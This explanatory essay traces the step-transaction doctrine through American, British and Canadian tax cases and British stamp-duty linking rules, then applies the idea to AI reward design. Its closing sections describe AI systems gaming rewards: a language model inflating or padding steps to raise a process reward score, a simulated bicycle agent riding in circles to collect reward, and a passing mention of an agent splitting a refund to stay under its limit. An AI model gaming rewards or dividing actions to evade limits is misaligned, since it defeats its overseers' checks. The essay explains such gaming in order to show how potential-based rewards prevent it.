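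The Tax Adviser points out that the economic and legal effects were the same in both rulings, and attributes the difference in tax entirely to the form of the last step. The exemption is meant for owners who stay invested, yet with these figures the shareholder who took more of her payment in shares pays tax on three times as much gain.

An adviser who knows both rulings can get either treatment by choosing between a merger and a liquidation. A company that chooses badly has less room to correct the mistake, because taxpayers are generally bound by the form they chose.

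### Steps that never happened

Later cases are more cautious than the Tax Court's comparison with a journey, which suggests that a court may rearrange the steps freely. The Tax Adviser's guide to the doctrine explains that the IRS generally cannot reorder the steps people took, or invent new ones, just to create more tax. The guide cites *Grove v. Commissioner* (1973), which drew on *Sheppard v. United States* (1966). In a 1978 ruling, the IRS accepted that it could not reverse the order of the steps, at least on the facts it was considering.

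In *Esmark, Inc. v. Commissioner* (1988), the IRS relied on steps that never happened. The oil company Mobil bought Esmark shares from the public, then traded them to Esmark for shares in one of Esmark's energy subsidiaries. The IRS wanted to tax Esmark as if it had sold the subsidiary to Mobil for cash and used the cash to buy back its own shares from the public.

The Tax Court refused because Esmark had done neither of these things. It accepted that there was an overall plan, that saving tax was a significant reason for it, and that the parties could have arranged the deal differently. But Mobil had all the rights of an owner while it held the Esmark shares, and each step had "permanent economic consequences".

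The line between removing a step and inventing one is not always clear. United never formally paid Gregory the dividend on which she was taxed, so the government's version of her deal also included something that had not happened. But that version removed a detour that Gregory's shares had taken through Averill. In *Esmark*, the IRS's version carried more tax but was no more direct than the actual deal. In the actual deal, Mobil's cash went straight to the public, while the Esmark shares passed through Mobil. In the IRS's version, the shares would have gone straight to Esmark, while the cash passed through Esmark.

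In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Commissioner* (1998), the Tax Court also required the IRS to offer a plausible alternative explanation that "accounts for ALL the results of the transaction". An explanation that left out some of the results would describe a different deal. Brorby's account of the Weston deal passes this test because it explains why Elder had the supermarket, why Associated had the other assets and $300,000, and why the minority shareholders had been paid.

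### Routes that Congress provided

Some steps lack substance because Congress designed them that way. *Summa Holdings, Inc. v. Commissioner* (Sixth Circuit, 2017) involved two examples. Congress created the domestic international sales corporation, or DISC, to give American exporters a tax benefit, and a DISC may exist only on paper. A Roth IRA is a retirement account whose investments can grow free of income tax, though the law caps the owner's annual contributions. The taxpayers moved money through a DISC into Roth IRAs, and the IRS tried to recharacterise the payments.

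The Sixth Circuit ruled for the taxpayers. Courts recharacterise a transaction when its form misrepresents what happened. But Congress had made both the DISC and the Roth IRA "all form and no substance", so there was no underlying reality for a court to tax instead.

Judges have since disagreed about how far this reasoning extends. In the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), Judge Murphy read *Summa Holdings* narrowly, as a case about a benefit that Congress had explicitly granted to transactions without substance. Judge Eid, who dissented, pointed out that the Sixth Circuit had concluded it would make no difference if Congress had let Roth IRAs own DISCs by oversight. In her view, the government cannot disregard steps that the code permits just because together they lead to a result Congress did not intend.

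Eid describes an important part of the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, because the taxpayers' win did not depend on whether anyone in Congress had thought about the combination. But the case does not show that any series of permitted steps is safe. Both devices in *Summa Holdings* were meant to reduce tax, whereas the exemption in *Gregory* was meant to help companies rearrange a business. A taxpayer who uses a provision for its intended purpose has a better claim to keep the benefit, even if she combines it with another in a way that surprises the tax authority.

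### Where the transaction begins and ends

All these arguments assume that the court knows which steps to consider. In *Commissioner v. Court Holding Co.* (1945), the Supreme Court held that every step from the start of negotiations to the completion of a sale is relevant. A court must still decide whether to include a company reorganisation the owner carried out just before selling, or a loan she repaid just afterwards.

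The question also arises under the economic substance doctrine, a related rule that Congress wrote into section 7701(o) of the tax code in 2010. If the doctrine is relevant to a transaction, the taxpayer keeps the tax benefits only if the transaction meaningfully changes her economic position, apart from its effect on federal income tax, and she had a substantial purpose for it other than saving that tax. The section defines "transaction" to include a series of transactions.

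The step-transaction doctrine determines what several steps amount to together, and the resulting transaction may be entirely genuine, as in *King Enterprises*. The economic substance doctrine denies a tax benefit because the transaction that produced it achieved too little else. In *GSS Holdings (Liberty) Inc. v. United States* (2023), the Federal Circuit set aside a decision against a taxpayer because the trial court had blended the two doctrines. The distinction matters because two steps can depend on each other and both have economic substance, while a step that lacks substance may be unconnected to the steps around it.

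Joining the steps can favour either side. A taxpayer may want a court to judge each step alone if each is ordinary by itself. If the series ends in a genuine sale, she may want the court to judge it as a whole, so that the sale's purpose also counts for the artificial steps before it. Liberty Global, an American telecommunications company with a British parent, made versions of both arguments.

#### Liberty Global's four steps

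In 2018 Liberty Global indirectly owned a majority of Telenet, a Belgian group. It wanted to transfer its stake to its British parent without paying tax on a gain of $2.4 billion. An American company could treat its gain on the sale of a foreign company as a dividend, up to the amount of the foreign company's accumulated earnings. It could then deduct the dividend under a provision Congress had added in 2017. To avoid the tax, Liberty Global therefore needed Telenet to have large accumulated earnings on paper.

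The district court found that Liberty Global's first three steps "manufactured" $4.8 billion of earnings. The Telenet companies rearranged their shares and debts, moved a financing subsidiary up the group for $4, and changed the legal form of the main operating company so that American tax law would treat it as a separate corporation. The United States would normally have taxed such earnings, but only if the foreign company had an American shareholder on the last day of its tax year. In the fourth step, Liberty Global's subsidiary sold the Telenet stake to the British parent before that year ended. The four steps, code-named Project Soy, took four days.

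The Treasury issued a regulation in 2019 to close the gap. Liberty Global complied at first, then filed an amended return and sued for a refund of nearly $110 million. In 2022 the federal district court in Colorado held the regulation invalid because the Treasury had issued it without the required public consultation. But in October 2023 the same court relied on section 7701(o) to reject the refund.

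Liberty Global had conceded that the first three steps failed both statutory conditions. It argued that the economic substance doctrine was not relevant to them because they were basic business choices, such as forming a corporation or selecting its tax classification. The district court replied that it should consider Project Soy as a whole, which was not a basic business choice even if some of its parts were. The company had also admitted that it would probably not have taken the first three steps without expecting the fourth. A court applying the interdependence test asks a similar question, but here the court used the answer to define the transaction, not to tax the steps as one.

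The Tenth Circuit affirmed that decision two to one on April 21, 2026. Judge Murphy relied on the statutory definition of a transaction and on how tightly the steps fitted together. He also warned that if a basic step could protect the series that contained it, tax advisers would quickly learn to add such steps to their schemes.

The courts judged the four steps together but disregarded only the first three. The sale still counted, and without the artificial earnings its $2.4 billion gain was taxable. Liberty Global argued on appeal that the doctrine had to apply to all the steps or to none. If the courts had disregarded the sale as well, there would have been no gain to tax. The appeals court did not rule on this argument because Liberty Global had not raised it in the district court. *Gregory* suggests that a court can use the whole series to judge a step without treating every step the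 same way. The courts there read the whole plan to understand what Averill was for, and then disregarded only Averill.

#### The dispute over relevance

Eid mainly objected that the district court's reading made the word "relevant" redundant. If the doctrine applied whenever a transaction failed the two conditions, Congress would not have needed to limit it to transactions to which it was relevant. She would apply it only if the provision granting the benefit depends on economic reality or motive, as a provision about a "loss" or a "reorganization" does. Otherwise, she argued, courts could penalise people for using options that Congress had created to encourage certain behaviour or to make tax easier to administer.

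She also considered the gain real. According to Fenwick's *Tenth Circuit Upholds Controversial Application of the Economic Substance Doctrine*, she reasoned that Telenet's assets had risen in value and Liberty Global had only chosen when to realise the increase. She compared this to *Cottage Savings Association v. Commissioner* (1991), in which the Supreme Court allowed a taxpayer to claim genuine losses from a sale it had made to reduce its tax.

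The argument about wording is the stronger one. The word "relevant" appears twice in the statute, and Murphy called the dispute over a separate relevance test a "red herring" because he thought Liberty Global would lose anyway. Eid prefers to examine each component separately, which is harder to reconcile with a statute that defines a transaction to include a series of transactions. Her approach would also have made *Gregory* a closer case, because the transfer to Averill fitted the definition of a reorganisation on its own.

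The U.S. Tax Court agreed with Eid on the first point in *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), holding that section 7701(o) requires a decision about relevance that is separate from the two conditions. Mondaq's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* reports that one trade association counted four competing standards for that decision, from the district court, the Tenth Circuit's majority, its dissenting judge and the Tax Court. Business groups also stressed the cost of the uncertainty. A taxpayer who loses under the doctrine faces a penalty of 20 to 40 per cent of the unpaid tax, and good faith is no defence.

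The full Tenth Circuit declined to reconsider *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026) on August 17, 2026. Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit rejects invitation for full-court review of tax-avoidance case* (2026) gives the vote as nine to three. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Latest Tax Updates* (2026), Liberty Global disclosed in November that it would ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. The government is separately trying to collect about $284 million in tax and penalties that it claims the company owes for 2018.

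## Composite transactions in Britain and series of transactions in Canada

British courts took up the problem later than American ones, and a precedent made it harder for them to address. The *Duke of Westminster* case (1936) concerned payments the Duke had arranged for his gardener and other staff. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that judges could not look behind a genuine transaction to some supposed underlying substance. Taxpayers took this to mean that every genuine step had its own tax result.

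Lord Wilberforce rejected that reading in the House of Lords case *Ramsay (W T) Ltd v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (1981). He kept the precedent, but said it did not require a court to look at a transaction "in blinkers". If the parties intended several steps to operate together, the court could treat them as one for tax purposes. British lawyers call such a planned series a composite transaction.

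### Two loans and a worthless company

W. T. Ramsay Ltd, a farming company, made a gain of £187,977 when it sold its farm in 1973. To offset the gain, it bought a ready-made scheme from a firm that specialised in them. A customer told the firm how large a gain he wanted to cancel, and the firm filled in the figures.

According to the law report on uniset.ca, Ramsay paid £185,034 for shares in a new company, Caithmead, and made it two loans of £218,750 each at 11 per cent interest, repayable after 30 and 31 years. Ramsay could, once only, lower the rate on one loan and raise the rate on the other by the same amount. A week later it cut the first loan's rate to zero and raised the second's to 22 per cent. This made the second loan worth far more than Ramsay had lent, and Ramsay sold it for £391,481. Ramsay lost nothing on the first loan, because Caithmead soon went into liquidation and then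 had to repay it in full. Caithmead bore the burden of the expensive second loan, so its shares lost nearly all their value.

| Asset | Ramsay paid | Ramsay received | Result | Tax treatment Ramsay wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First loan | £218,750 | £218,750 | None | None |
| Second loan | £218,750 | £391,481 | Gain of £172,731 | Exempt |
| Caithmead shares | £185,034 | £9,387 | Loss of £175,647 | Deductible |
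| Total | £622,534 | £619,618 | Loss of £2,916 | Deduction of £175,647 |

Before fees and interest, Ramsay had lost £2,916 but claimed a loss sixty times as large. A finance house had lent the money on terms that guaranteed repayment. The consultants admitted in a letter that the scheme had no commercial justification and that the customer was certain to lose what it cost him.

In Ramsay, Lord Wilberforce thought it would be a faulty analysis to stop at the one step that produced the loss, since that loss merely reflected the gain. He found neither a gain nor a loss over the scheme as a whole. No contract obliged anyone to finish the steps, but everyone expected to finish them, and there was "no likelihood in practice" that they would not.

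The Lords also had a narrower ground for the same result. The exemption did not cover loans that resembled a tradeable investment, and Lord Wilberforce thought the second loan did. On that view, the gain was taxable even if the sale was considered alone, and it would have offset almost all of the loss. The Lords therefore did not need to join the steps to defeat this scheme, but doing so meant that courts would not have to find a technical flaw in each new scheme.

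The Lords heard Ramsay's appeal alongside that of Denis Rawling, who had divided a single asset. Rawling borrowed £543,600 to buy the right to receive a trust fund of £600,000 the following year. At his request, the trustee moved £315,000 of the fund into another trust, which his brother had set up for him. Rawling then sold his rights in the first trust for £231,130 and his rights in the second for £312,100. The law exempted a gain on rights in a trust created for the seller's benefit, but not on rights he had bought for money. Rawling therefore claimed a loss of £312,470 on the first sale and an exemption for the second, although the two sales had returned all but £370 of his purchase price. Lord Wilberforce again refused to consider the loss-making step on its own.

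Ramsay's barrister called the government's argument revolutionary and circular, because it drew a general principle from the facts of these two cases and then applied it to those same facts. The taxpayers also argued that Parliament should close any gap in its own legislation. Lord Wilberforce answered that courts need not stand still while avoidance techniques improved. If they did, the Treasury would lose tax, or Parliament would have to block one scheme after another. He found support in American decisions, including an opinion by Learned Hand, though he expected British judges to draw the line elsewhere because they claimed less power to make law.

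### A company that kept the money

The charge of circularity had some force, because *Ramsay* did not settle whether the principle extended to schemes that, like the Dawson family's, left the parties in a new position. George Dawson and his sons had agreed to sell their companies to Wood Bastow, and only a binding contract was missing. On advice, they routed the sale through Greenjacket, a new company in the Isle of Man. They exchanged their shares for shares in Greenjacket, which then sold the companies to Wood Bastow for cash. The parties made all the arrangements in one afternoon.

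An exchange of shares that gave the acquiring company control was exempt from immediate tax. Greenjacket had no gain to report, because the law treated it as having acquired the shares at their market value. The Dawsons would owe tax only if and when they sold their Greenjacket shares.

The lower courts ruled for the family. They confined *Ramsay* to schemes that cancelled themselves out, whereas this one had what one judge called "enduring legal consequences" because Greenjacket still existed and still held the money. When the House of Lords decided *Furniss (Inspector of Taxes) v D.E.R Dawson* (1984), Lord Fraser accepted that the cases differed in this way but denied that the difference mattered. The two steps belonged to one plan, and together they were a sale by the Dawsons to Wood Bastow.

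Lord Brightman, who gave the main speech in *Furniss (Inspector of Taxes) v Dawson*, set two conditions for ignoring a step in a transaction. The step must be part of a preordained series of transactions, which may or may not achieve a genuine business aim, and it must have no business purpose apart from avoiding tax. If both conditions are met, the court ignores the step and applies the statute to the end result.

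He distinguished a step without a business purpose from one without a business effect. Greenjacket's purchase had business effects, but the family had no business reason for it. He also held that the lack of a contract did not save the scheme. Under the American binding-commitment test, the Dawsons could have kept the steps separate simply by leaving the sale unsigned.

*Furniss* was harder to justify than *Ramsay*. Lord Oliver pointed out four years later, in a speech that Tax Management India reproduces, that the court in *Ramsay* had looked only at the result the parties intended and produced. In *Furniss* it had rebuilt their transactions into a direct sale by the Dawsons, who never received the cash. The IRS asked for a similar reconstruction in *Esmark* and failed. The reconstruction in *Furniss* could also have taxed the same gain twice, once on the sale and again when the Dawsons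 disposed of their Greenjacket shares. Lord Templeman addressed this by treating them as having bought those shares for the price that Wood Bastow paid, so that they would later owe tax only on any further increase in value.

### How certain the last step must be

Unlike the Dawsons, the White family exchanged their shares before they knew their buyer and their price. They owned a company called Queensferry, and by the summer of 1976 they were discussing a merger with Cee-N-Cee and a sale to Oriel. After a discouraging meeting with Oriel in June, they arranged to acquire Millor, an Isle of Man company that could be used in either deal. On July 19 they exchanged their Queensferry shares for shares in Millor. On August 9 Oriel asked to defer part of its payment, and the Whites' side walked out for a time before the parties agreed on a sale by Millor.

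The House of Lords heard the case in 1988 with two others and ruled for the taxpayers by three votes to two. According to the summary of *Craven (IOT) v White (Stephen); Inland Revenue Commissioners v Bowater Property Developments*, the majority would treat the steps as one transaction only if, when the intermediate step was taken, there was no practical likelihood that the later steps would not follow. Lord Oliver thought "preordained" meant more than planned. In his view, it required some certainty about the end result and some control over it, and the parties must at least have agreed the principal terms.

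This standard falls between two of the American tests. A taxpayer cannot keep the steps separate just by leaving a contract unsigned, but intending the end result is not enough to join them. The Whites hoped to sell to Oriel, but on July 19 they could not make Oriel buy.

The majority judged the series as of the date of the earlier step. Lord Oliver thought that a transaction does not change its nature because an event that was uncertain at the time later happens. Justice Harlan had a related concern in *Gordon* about leaving the tax on a step undecided.

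In *Bowater*, one of the companion cases, a company in the Bowater group was negotiating to sell land to Milton Pipes. Each seller of land could claim a £50,000 exemption from development land tax, so in March 1980 the company sold the land in equal shares to five other companies in the group, which could claim £250,000 between them. The customer-service agent that divided a $300 refund into three used the same method to stay within its limit. But Milton Pipes withdrew in July, returned the following February and bought the land in October 1981 for £260,000, well above the £202,500 first discussed. The Lords treated the steps as separate because, although the group had divided the land to save tax on a sale, it had no assurance at the time that this sale would take place.

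The dissenting judges thought the majority had made the success of tax avoidance depend on timing. Lord Templeman argued that *Furniss* would have been decided the same way if the Dawsons had exchanged their shares a week or a month before they finished bargaining. Lord Goff read "preordained" as simply decided in advance. His example was an owner who transfers property solely to avoid tax and then sells it at auction, as he had always planned. Nobody knows the buyer or the price at the time of the transfer, so Lord Oliver's test would treat the steps as separate.

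Lord Jauncey, in the majority, acknowledged the complaint that taxpayers could escape by postponing their arrangements for the second step. He replied that the court should apply the statute to the facts and not become "the third arm of the revenue". His reply explains why judges might tolerate the gap, but the gap remains. The auction example illustrates it well because the buyer's identity has no bearing on why the owner made the transfer. However, the majority's test lets a taxpayer know the tax on a step when he takes it, while under Lord Goff's test he might have to wait for a tribunal to decide what he had planned.

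### An artificial risk

A test based on practical certainty gives taxpayers a reason to make their transactions slightly uncertain. In *Inland Revenue Commissioners v Scottish Provident Institution* (2004), the parties granted each other options to buy gilts (British government bonds). They timed the options around a change in the tax rules so that exercising them would create a deductible loss. If both sides exercised their options, the purchases would offset each other.

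The parties had left some chance that they would not exercise their options together. They set one option's strike price, the price at which its holder could buy, at 90. The magazine Taxation (2004) reports that the Lords thought the parties had chosen this figure deliberately, to create that artificial possibility. The risk had no commercial justification and was part of the scheme, so the Lords disregarded it, treated the options as one composite transaction, and found no real loss.

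The result in *Scottish Provident* is consistent with *Craven v. White* because the uncertainty had a different source. In *Craven*, Oriel was an independent buyer that could have refused the Whites' terms, whereas the parties in *Scottish Provident* added the risk themselves. A court applying the test must therefore consider why there was uncertainty as well as estimate the probability. This is harder when a risk serves a business purpose and also happens to help the tax plan.

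### From doctrine to statutory interpretation

On the same day in November 2004, the same five judges of the House of Lords ruled for the taxpayer in *Barclays Mercantile Business Finance Ltd v Mawson (Inspector of Taxes)*. The leasing company Barclays Mercantile had paid about £91 million for a gas pipeline under the Irish Sea and leased it back to the seller, the Irish gas company BGE, for a main period of 31 years. It then claimed capital allowances, which are tax deductions for the cost of business equipment.

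The tax authority wanted to include what happened to the money. According to Taxation, security arrangements tied up the purchase price so tightly that BGE held it for "perhaps a millisecond". Barclays Mercantile replied that these arrangements were separate and that it knew little about them. The tax commissioners, the tribunal that first heard the case, agreed with the tax authority that they should look at the transactions as a whole.

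The Lords decided the appeal on the statute's requirements, which allowed a business to claim the allowance if it had spent money on equipment for its trade and owned the equipment as a result. Barclays Mercantile was in the business of leasing, had paid for the pipeline and owned it. What BGE could do with the money afterwards did not affect whether Barclays Mercantile met those conditions.

*Furniss* had seemed to create a special rule for tax schemes, with two conditions. After *Barclays Mercantile Business Finance Ltd v Mawson (HM Inspector of Taxes)*, a British court starts with the statutory provision instead. It works out what Parliament meant the provision to cover, looks realistically at what the parties did, and decides whether the provision applies. The scope of the transaction then depends on the statute. A provision about losses requires the court to ask whether anyone lost money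 overall, so in *Scottish Provident* it had to consider both options. The provision in *Barclays Mercantile* was about one party's spending, so the rest of the circle was irrelevant. The U.S. Court of Claims had similarly wondered whether each part of the tax code needed its own rule for joining steps.

The Supreme Court, which replaced the House of Lords as Britain's highest court in 2009, took the same approach in *UBS AG v Revenue and Customs* (2016). The bank had paid bonuses in shares through a series of preordained steps, with a restriction attached to the shares to qualify for an exemption. The Court read the exemption as covering only restrictions with a genuine business purpose and ruled against the bank.

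### Canada's series of transactions

In Canada, the tax statute itself allows steps to be joined. Under the general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR), the tax authority can deny a tax benefit if there is also an avoidance transaction and a misuse or abuse of the legislation (University of Toronto Faculty of Law, 2012). The benefit may come from a series of transactions, which section 248(10) of the Income Tax Act extends to include any related transactions "completed in contemplation of the series".

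The leading case concerns paid-up capital, which is roughly the amount shareholders have put into a company in return for their shares. A company can return this amount to them tax-free, but the law treats anything more as a dividend. Suppose a shareholder puts $100 into a parent company, which puts the same $100 into a subsidiary. Each company now has paid-up capital of $100, although the shareholder invested only $100. If the two companies merge, Canadian law cancels the subsidiary's paid-up capital so the merged company cannot return the same $100 tax-free twice.

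Copthorne Holdings owned a subsidiary with paid-up capital of $67,401,279, according to Mondaq's *Copthorne Holdings SCC Dismisses Taxpayers GAAR Appeal*. A direct merger would have eliminated that sum, so in 1993 Copthorne sold the subsidiary to another company in its group, making the two sister companies. Their merger the following year preserved the paid-up capital of both. In 1995 a successor company bought back shares from a foreign shareholder and used the preserved capital to make the payment tax-free. The tax authority treated the buy-back as part of the same series as the earlier steps, which produced a deemed dividend of $58 million, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bad News for Aggressive Taxpayers*.

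Both sides accepted that the sale and the merger formed a series. Thorsteinssons' *Supreme Court Rules in GAAR Case* notes that Copthorne did not specifically have the buy-back in mind at the time of the merger. Copthorne argued that the buy-back could not have been in contemplation of a series that was already over. Mondaq's *Crown Wins GAAR Case in the Supreme Court of Canada* reports that the company acted because of a later proposal to change the rules on foreign investment income. Osler's *Supreme Court Applies GAAR in Copthorne* records the argument that the new rules and a delay of about a year had together broken the series. The wider worry was that almost any transaction could become part of an old series if the company remembered the earlier steps and used them.

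On December 16, 2011, the Supreme Court of Canada dismissed the appeal in *Copthorne Holdings Ltd. v. Minister of National Revenue*. Justice Rothstein, writing for the Court, held that contemplation can run in either direction. A company may take the earlier steps with a later one in view, or look back at completed steps and act because of them. He accepted that the link must be more than a mere possibility or an extremely remote connection, and that delay and intervening events can count against it. They did not break the link here, because the companies had preserved the capital for a later withdrawal, which they made through the buy-back.

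This is still a broad definition, and Mondaq's *Implications of Copthorne on Tax Planning* describes the threshold for joining a series as low. But including a transaction in a series does not by itself change the tax on it. The tax authority must also show abuse, and the Court spent more than a third of its reasons on the purpose of the provisions Copthorne had used. In *Craven v. White*, by contrast, the taxpayers won once the Lords found no composite transaction, so the outcome depended entirely on where the series ended.

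The two approaches would probably have grouped the transactions differently in both cases. Under Lord Oliver's test, Copthorne's buy-back would have been a separate transaction, because nobody had decided on it when the companies merged. Under the Canadian definition, the sale of Queensferry would have belonged to the same series as the share exchange, because Millor sold the shares in order to use the arrangement the Whites had made. A Canadian court would then have had to decide whether the Whites had abused the exemption.

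Linking a transaction to earlier ones is less unfair to a taxpayer than it may seem. When Copthorne's successor bought back the shares, it knew about the sale and the merger and could have taken advice on whether the buy-back would be linked to them. The sellers in *King Enterprises* could not do this, because the merger came after their sale.

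## When splitting an action changes the total

Courts need to decide where a series of steps begins and ends only because the tax on the whole can differ from the total tax on the parts. British tax on property purchases is a clear example because it depends mainly on the price.

### Linked purchases under stamp duty

Buyers of land or buildings in England and Northern Ireland pay stamp duty land tax. The government's page *Stamp Duty Land Tax* lists the current rates for a home as zero on the first £125,000 of the price, 2 per cent on the next £125,000, 5 per cent on the next £675,000, 10 per cent on the next £575,000 and 12 per cent on anything above £1.5 million.

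Suppose a couple buys a house with large grounds for £500,000. They owe £15,000 in tax: £2,500 in the 2 per cent band and £12,500 in the 5 per cent band. If the husband bought the house for £250,000, his wife bought the grounds for £250,000, and the two purchases counted separately, each spouse would owe £2,500. The couple would save £10,000 by using the two lowest bands twice.

In general, if T(x) is the tax on a price of x, splitting a purchase into parts a and b saves tax when

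T(a) + T(b) < T(a + b).

Splitting a purchase lowers the tax when the average rate, T(x) ÷ x, is higher on the whole price than on each part. If the tax also included a large fixed fee for each purchase, buyers could save by merging purchases instead. Only a flat percentage with no threshold or fee gives the same total however people divide the price.

Splitting a purchase can also increase the tax. A buyer who already owns a home usually pays an extra 5 per cent on the whole price of another. Someone who buys two flats for £250,000 each from unconnected sellers therefore owes £2,500 on the first and £15,000 on the second. The total of £17,500 is £2,500 more than the tax on a single £500,000 house.

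Parliament dealt with the couple's scheme in section 108 of the Finance Act 2003, which applies to stamp duty land tax. The section links purchases that form "a single scheme, arrangement or series of transactions" between the same buyer and seller, or people connected with them. The buyers owe tax on the combined price, divided between the purchases in proportion to their prices, so the husband and wife would owe £7,500 each. Tax Journal's *SDLT linked transactions a long term relationship* explains that the rule is meant to stop buyers splitting a purchase to use the lower rates more than once.

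The calculation is simple, but someone must still decide which purchases to link. HMRC's *Stamp Duty Land Tax Manual*, the British tax authority's guide for its staff, treats this as a question of fact. Two purchases that belong to the same deal are linked even if they have separate contracts, but they are not linked merely because one followed the other. The buyer has to consider, among other things, whether the first purchase affected the terms of the second.

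HMRC's guidance, *Stamp Duty Land Tax: linked purchases or transfers*, describes a buyer who pays a builder £280,000 for a family home and later buys two more houses from the same builder as investments, at a special price of £275,000 each. If the three purchases were unrelated, the buyer would owe £39,000 in tax. Because the special price links them, the total is £58,998. The tax on the family home rises from £4,000 to £10,626 by the third purchase.

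Linked purchases can be any length of time apart, so a buyer may owe more tax on a house years after buying it. Justice Harlan wanted to avoid that kind of uncertainty in *Gordon*. The rule is also broader than the British test for a composite transaction, because the later purchases need not have been practically certain, or even planned, when the buyer made the first one. But it applies only if the purchases are between the same buyer and seller, or people connected with them. In a decision published by the Finance and Tax Tribunals, the tribunal held that the purchases of a freehold property and a right to use a nearby communal garden were not linked, because the buyer had acquired them from different vendors.

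### Five ways to combine step scores

Similarly, an AI agent's total reward can depend on how it divides its work. Suppose a language model solves 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 in two steps. It first expands the brackets to get 3x − 6 = 2x + 5, then collects the terms to get x = 11. A process reward model gives the first step 0.9 and the second 0.8.

The language model could split the second step by writing 3x = 2x + 11 before x = 11. We assume each half scores 0.8, as the whole step did. The model could also pad the two-step answer by copying the original equation as an extra line, which scores 1.0 because it contains no mistake.

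Four of the rules in the table combine these scores. The fifth uses an estimate of the model's chance of reaching the right answer. The estimate starts at 0.3, rises to 0.6 after the model multiplies out the brackets, and reaches 1.0 at the end. If the model splits the second step, the estimate passes through 0.8 between 0.6 and 1.0. These numbers are illustrative, and the totals leave out discounting.

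| Rule for the total | Two steps | Second step split | Copied line added | What the rule encourages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.7 | Splitting and padding |
| Sum of the scores, minus 1 per step | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 | Merging |
| Mean score | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.90 | Padding with easy steps |
| Lowest score | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Any division of the work that raises the weakest score |
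| Sum of the changes in the estimated chance of success | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | None of these |

With a plain sum, every line that scores above zero adds to the total. The model gains 0.8 by splitting the second step, without doing more mathematics. Dividing the same work into more steps to collect more reward is called step inflation.

Subtracting 1 for each step removes that gain, because no step can score more than 1. But every imperfect step now lowers the total, so the model can raise its total by merging steps. If it reached x = 11 in one line and scored 0.8, its total would rise from −0.3 to −0.2. A smaller penalty doesn't solve the problem, because no single penalty works for steps with different scores. At 0.5 per step, splitting the second step still raises the total from 0.7 to 1.0. At 0.8 per step, splitting the second step makes no difference, but splitting the first into two steps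 that score 0.9 each raises the total by 0.1.

Adding a line to an answer raises its mean score only if the line scores above the current mean. The model can therefore hide a mistake by adding high-scoring lines. If an answer has one good step at 0.9 and one bad step at 0.1, its mean is 0.5. Adding eight copied lines that each score 1.0 would raise the mean to 0.9.

If the total is the lowest step score, adding good steps cannot make up for a bad one, but the total still depends on where the model divides its work. If the scorer tends to give short steps higher scores and gives each half of the second step 0.95, splitting that step raises the total from 0.8 to 0.9. If the scorer is more likely to miss a weak inference in a long step, the model gains by merging steps instead. Scoring errors also count against long answers. If the scorer wrongly marks one sound step in ten as bad, at random,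 a flawless two-step answer has a 19 per cent chance of at least one bad mark, and a flawless ten-step answer has a 65 per cent chance.

Only the rule based on changes gives the same total in all these cases. The copied line adds nothing because it brings the model no closer to the answer, and the two halves of the second step add up to the same 0.4 as the whole step. Developers have tried versions of this rule and of the lowest-score rule on language models.

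The rule rewards the change in the estimate, not the estimate itself. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* makes this distinction between rewarding how good a state is and rewarding an improvement in it. If the model received the full estimate after every step, the two-step answer would earn 1.6 and the split answer 2.4, so the model could earn more by adding steps while the estimate was high.

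### Why the reward must be a difference

Any reward that is fully indifferent to splitting has the same form as the fifth rule. The derivation is elementary and needs only subtraction.

Let r(a, b) be the reward for a step from state a to state b, without discounting. If splitting is never to change the total, then for any three states a, b and c,

r(a, b) + r(b, c) = r(a, c).

Choose any state as a reference point and call it o. Define Φ(x) as r(o, x), the reward for going from o to x. The condition holds for every starting state, so it holds for o:

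r(o, b) + r(b, c) = r(o, c).

In terms of Φ, this is Φ(b) + r(b, c) = Φ(c), and therefore

r(b, c) = Φ(c) − Φ(b).

The reward for a step is the change in Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state and that researchers call a potential function. The total reward for a series of steps therefore depends on the starting and final states but not on the path between them. A step that leaves the state unchanged earns nothing, and undoing a step loses exactly what the step earned.

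The rule for linked purchases also has this form, where the potential is the tax on the total price to date. If the couple buys the house first, they pay £2,500. When they later buy the grounds, they pay £7,500 on the grounds and another £5,000 on the house, which together equal the increase in total tax from £2,500 to £15,000. Parliament could therefore keep its rising bands and still remove the gain from splitting, as long as the purchases count as linked.

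The derivation applies to rewards whose total stays the same whether a route is divided into stages or takes a detour, because b can be any state, including one far out of the way. A toll of £1 a mile meets only a weaker condition. Dividing a given drive into stages does not change the toll, but taking a detour increases it.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

A step reward that ignores this condition can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it could collect the reward each time it headed towards the goal without losing any when it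 turned back.

The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the problem with a numerical example. An agent loses 1 point for each move, gains 100 for reaching the goal, and gains a bonus of 3 for each move towards it. A step forward therefore earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, for a net gain of 1. The agent can repeat this indefinitely, so it always gains by delaying its arrival.

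The solution is to subtract 3 for each move in the wrong direction. Going forward and back then gives a total reward of -2, the same as it would without any bonus. In Klassen's version, the positions on the way to the goal have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the agent receives the change in potential with each move. Lord Wilberforce treated Ramsay's circular loans similarly when he set the gain on one step against the loss on another.

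A year after the bicycle paper, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general rule. They studied reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards during training to guide the agent. Their shaping reward for an action a that takes the agent from state s to state s′ is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. If an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_H, the shaping rewards add up to

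[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴴ⁻¹[γΦ(s_H) − Φ(s_{H−1})] = γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀).

In this telescoping sum, each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Without discounting, only Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀) is left. A cycle ends in the state where it began, so its total shaping reward is zero.

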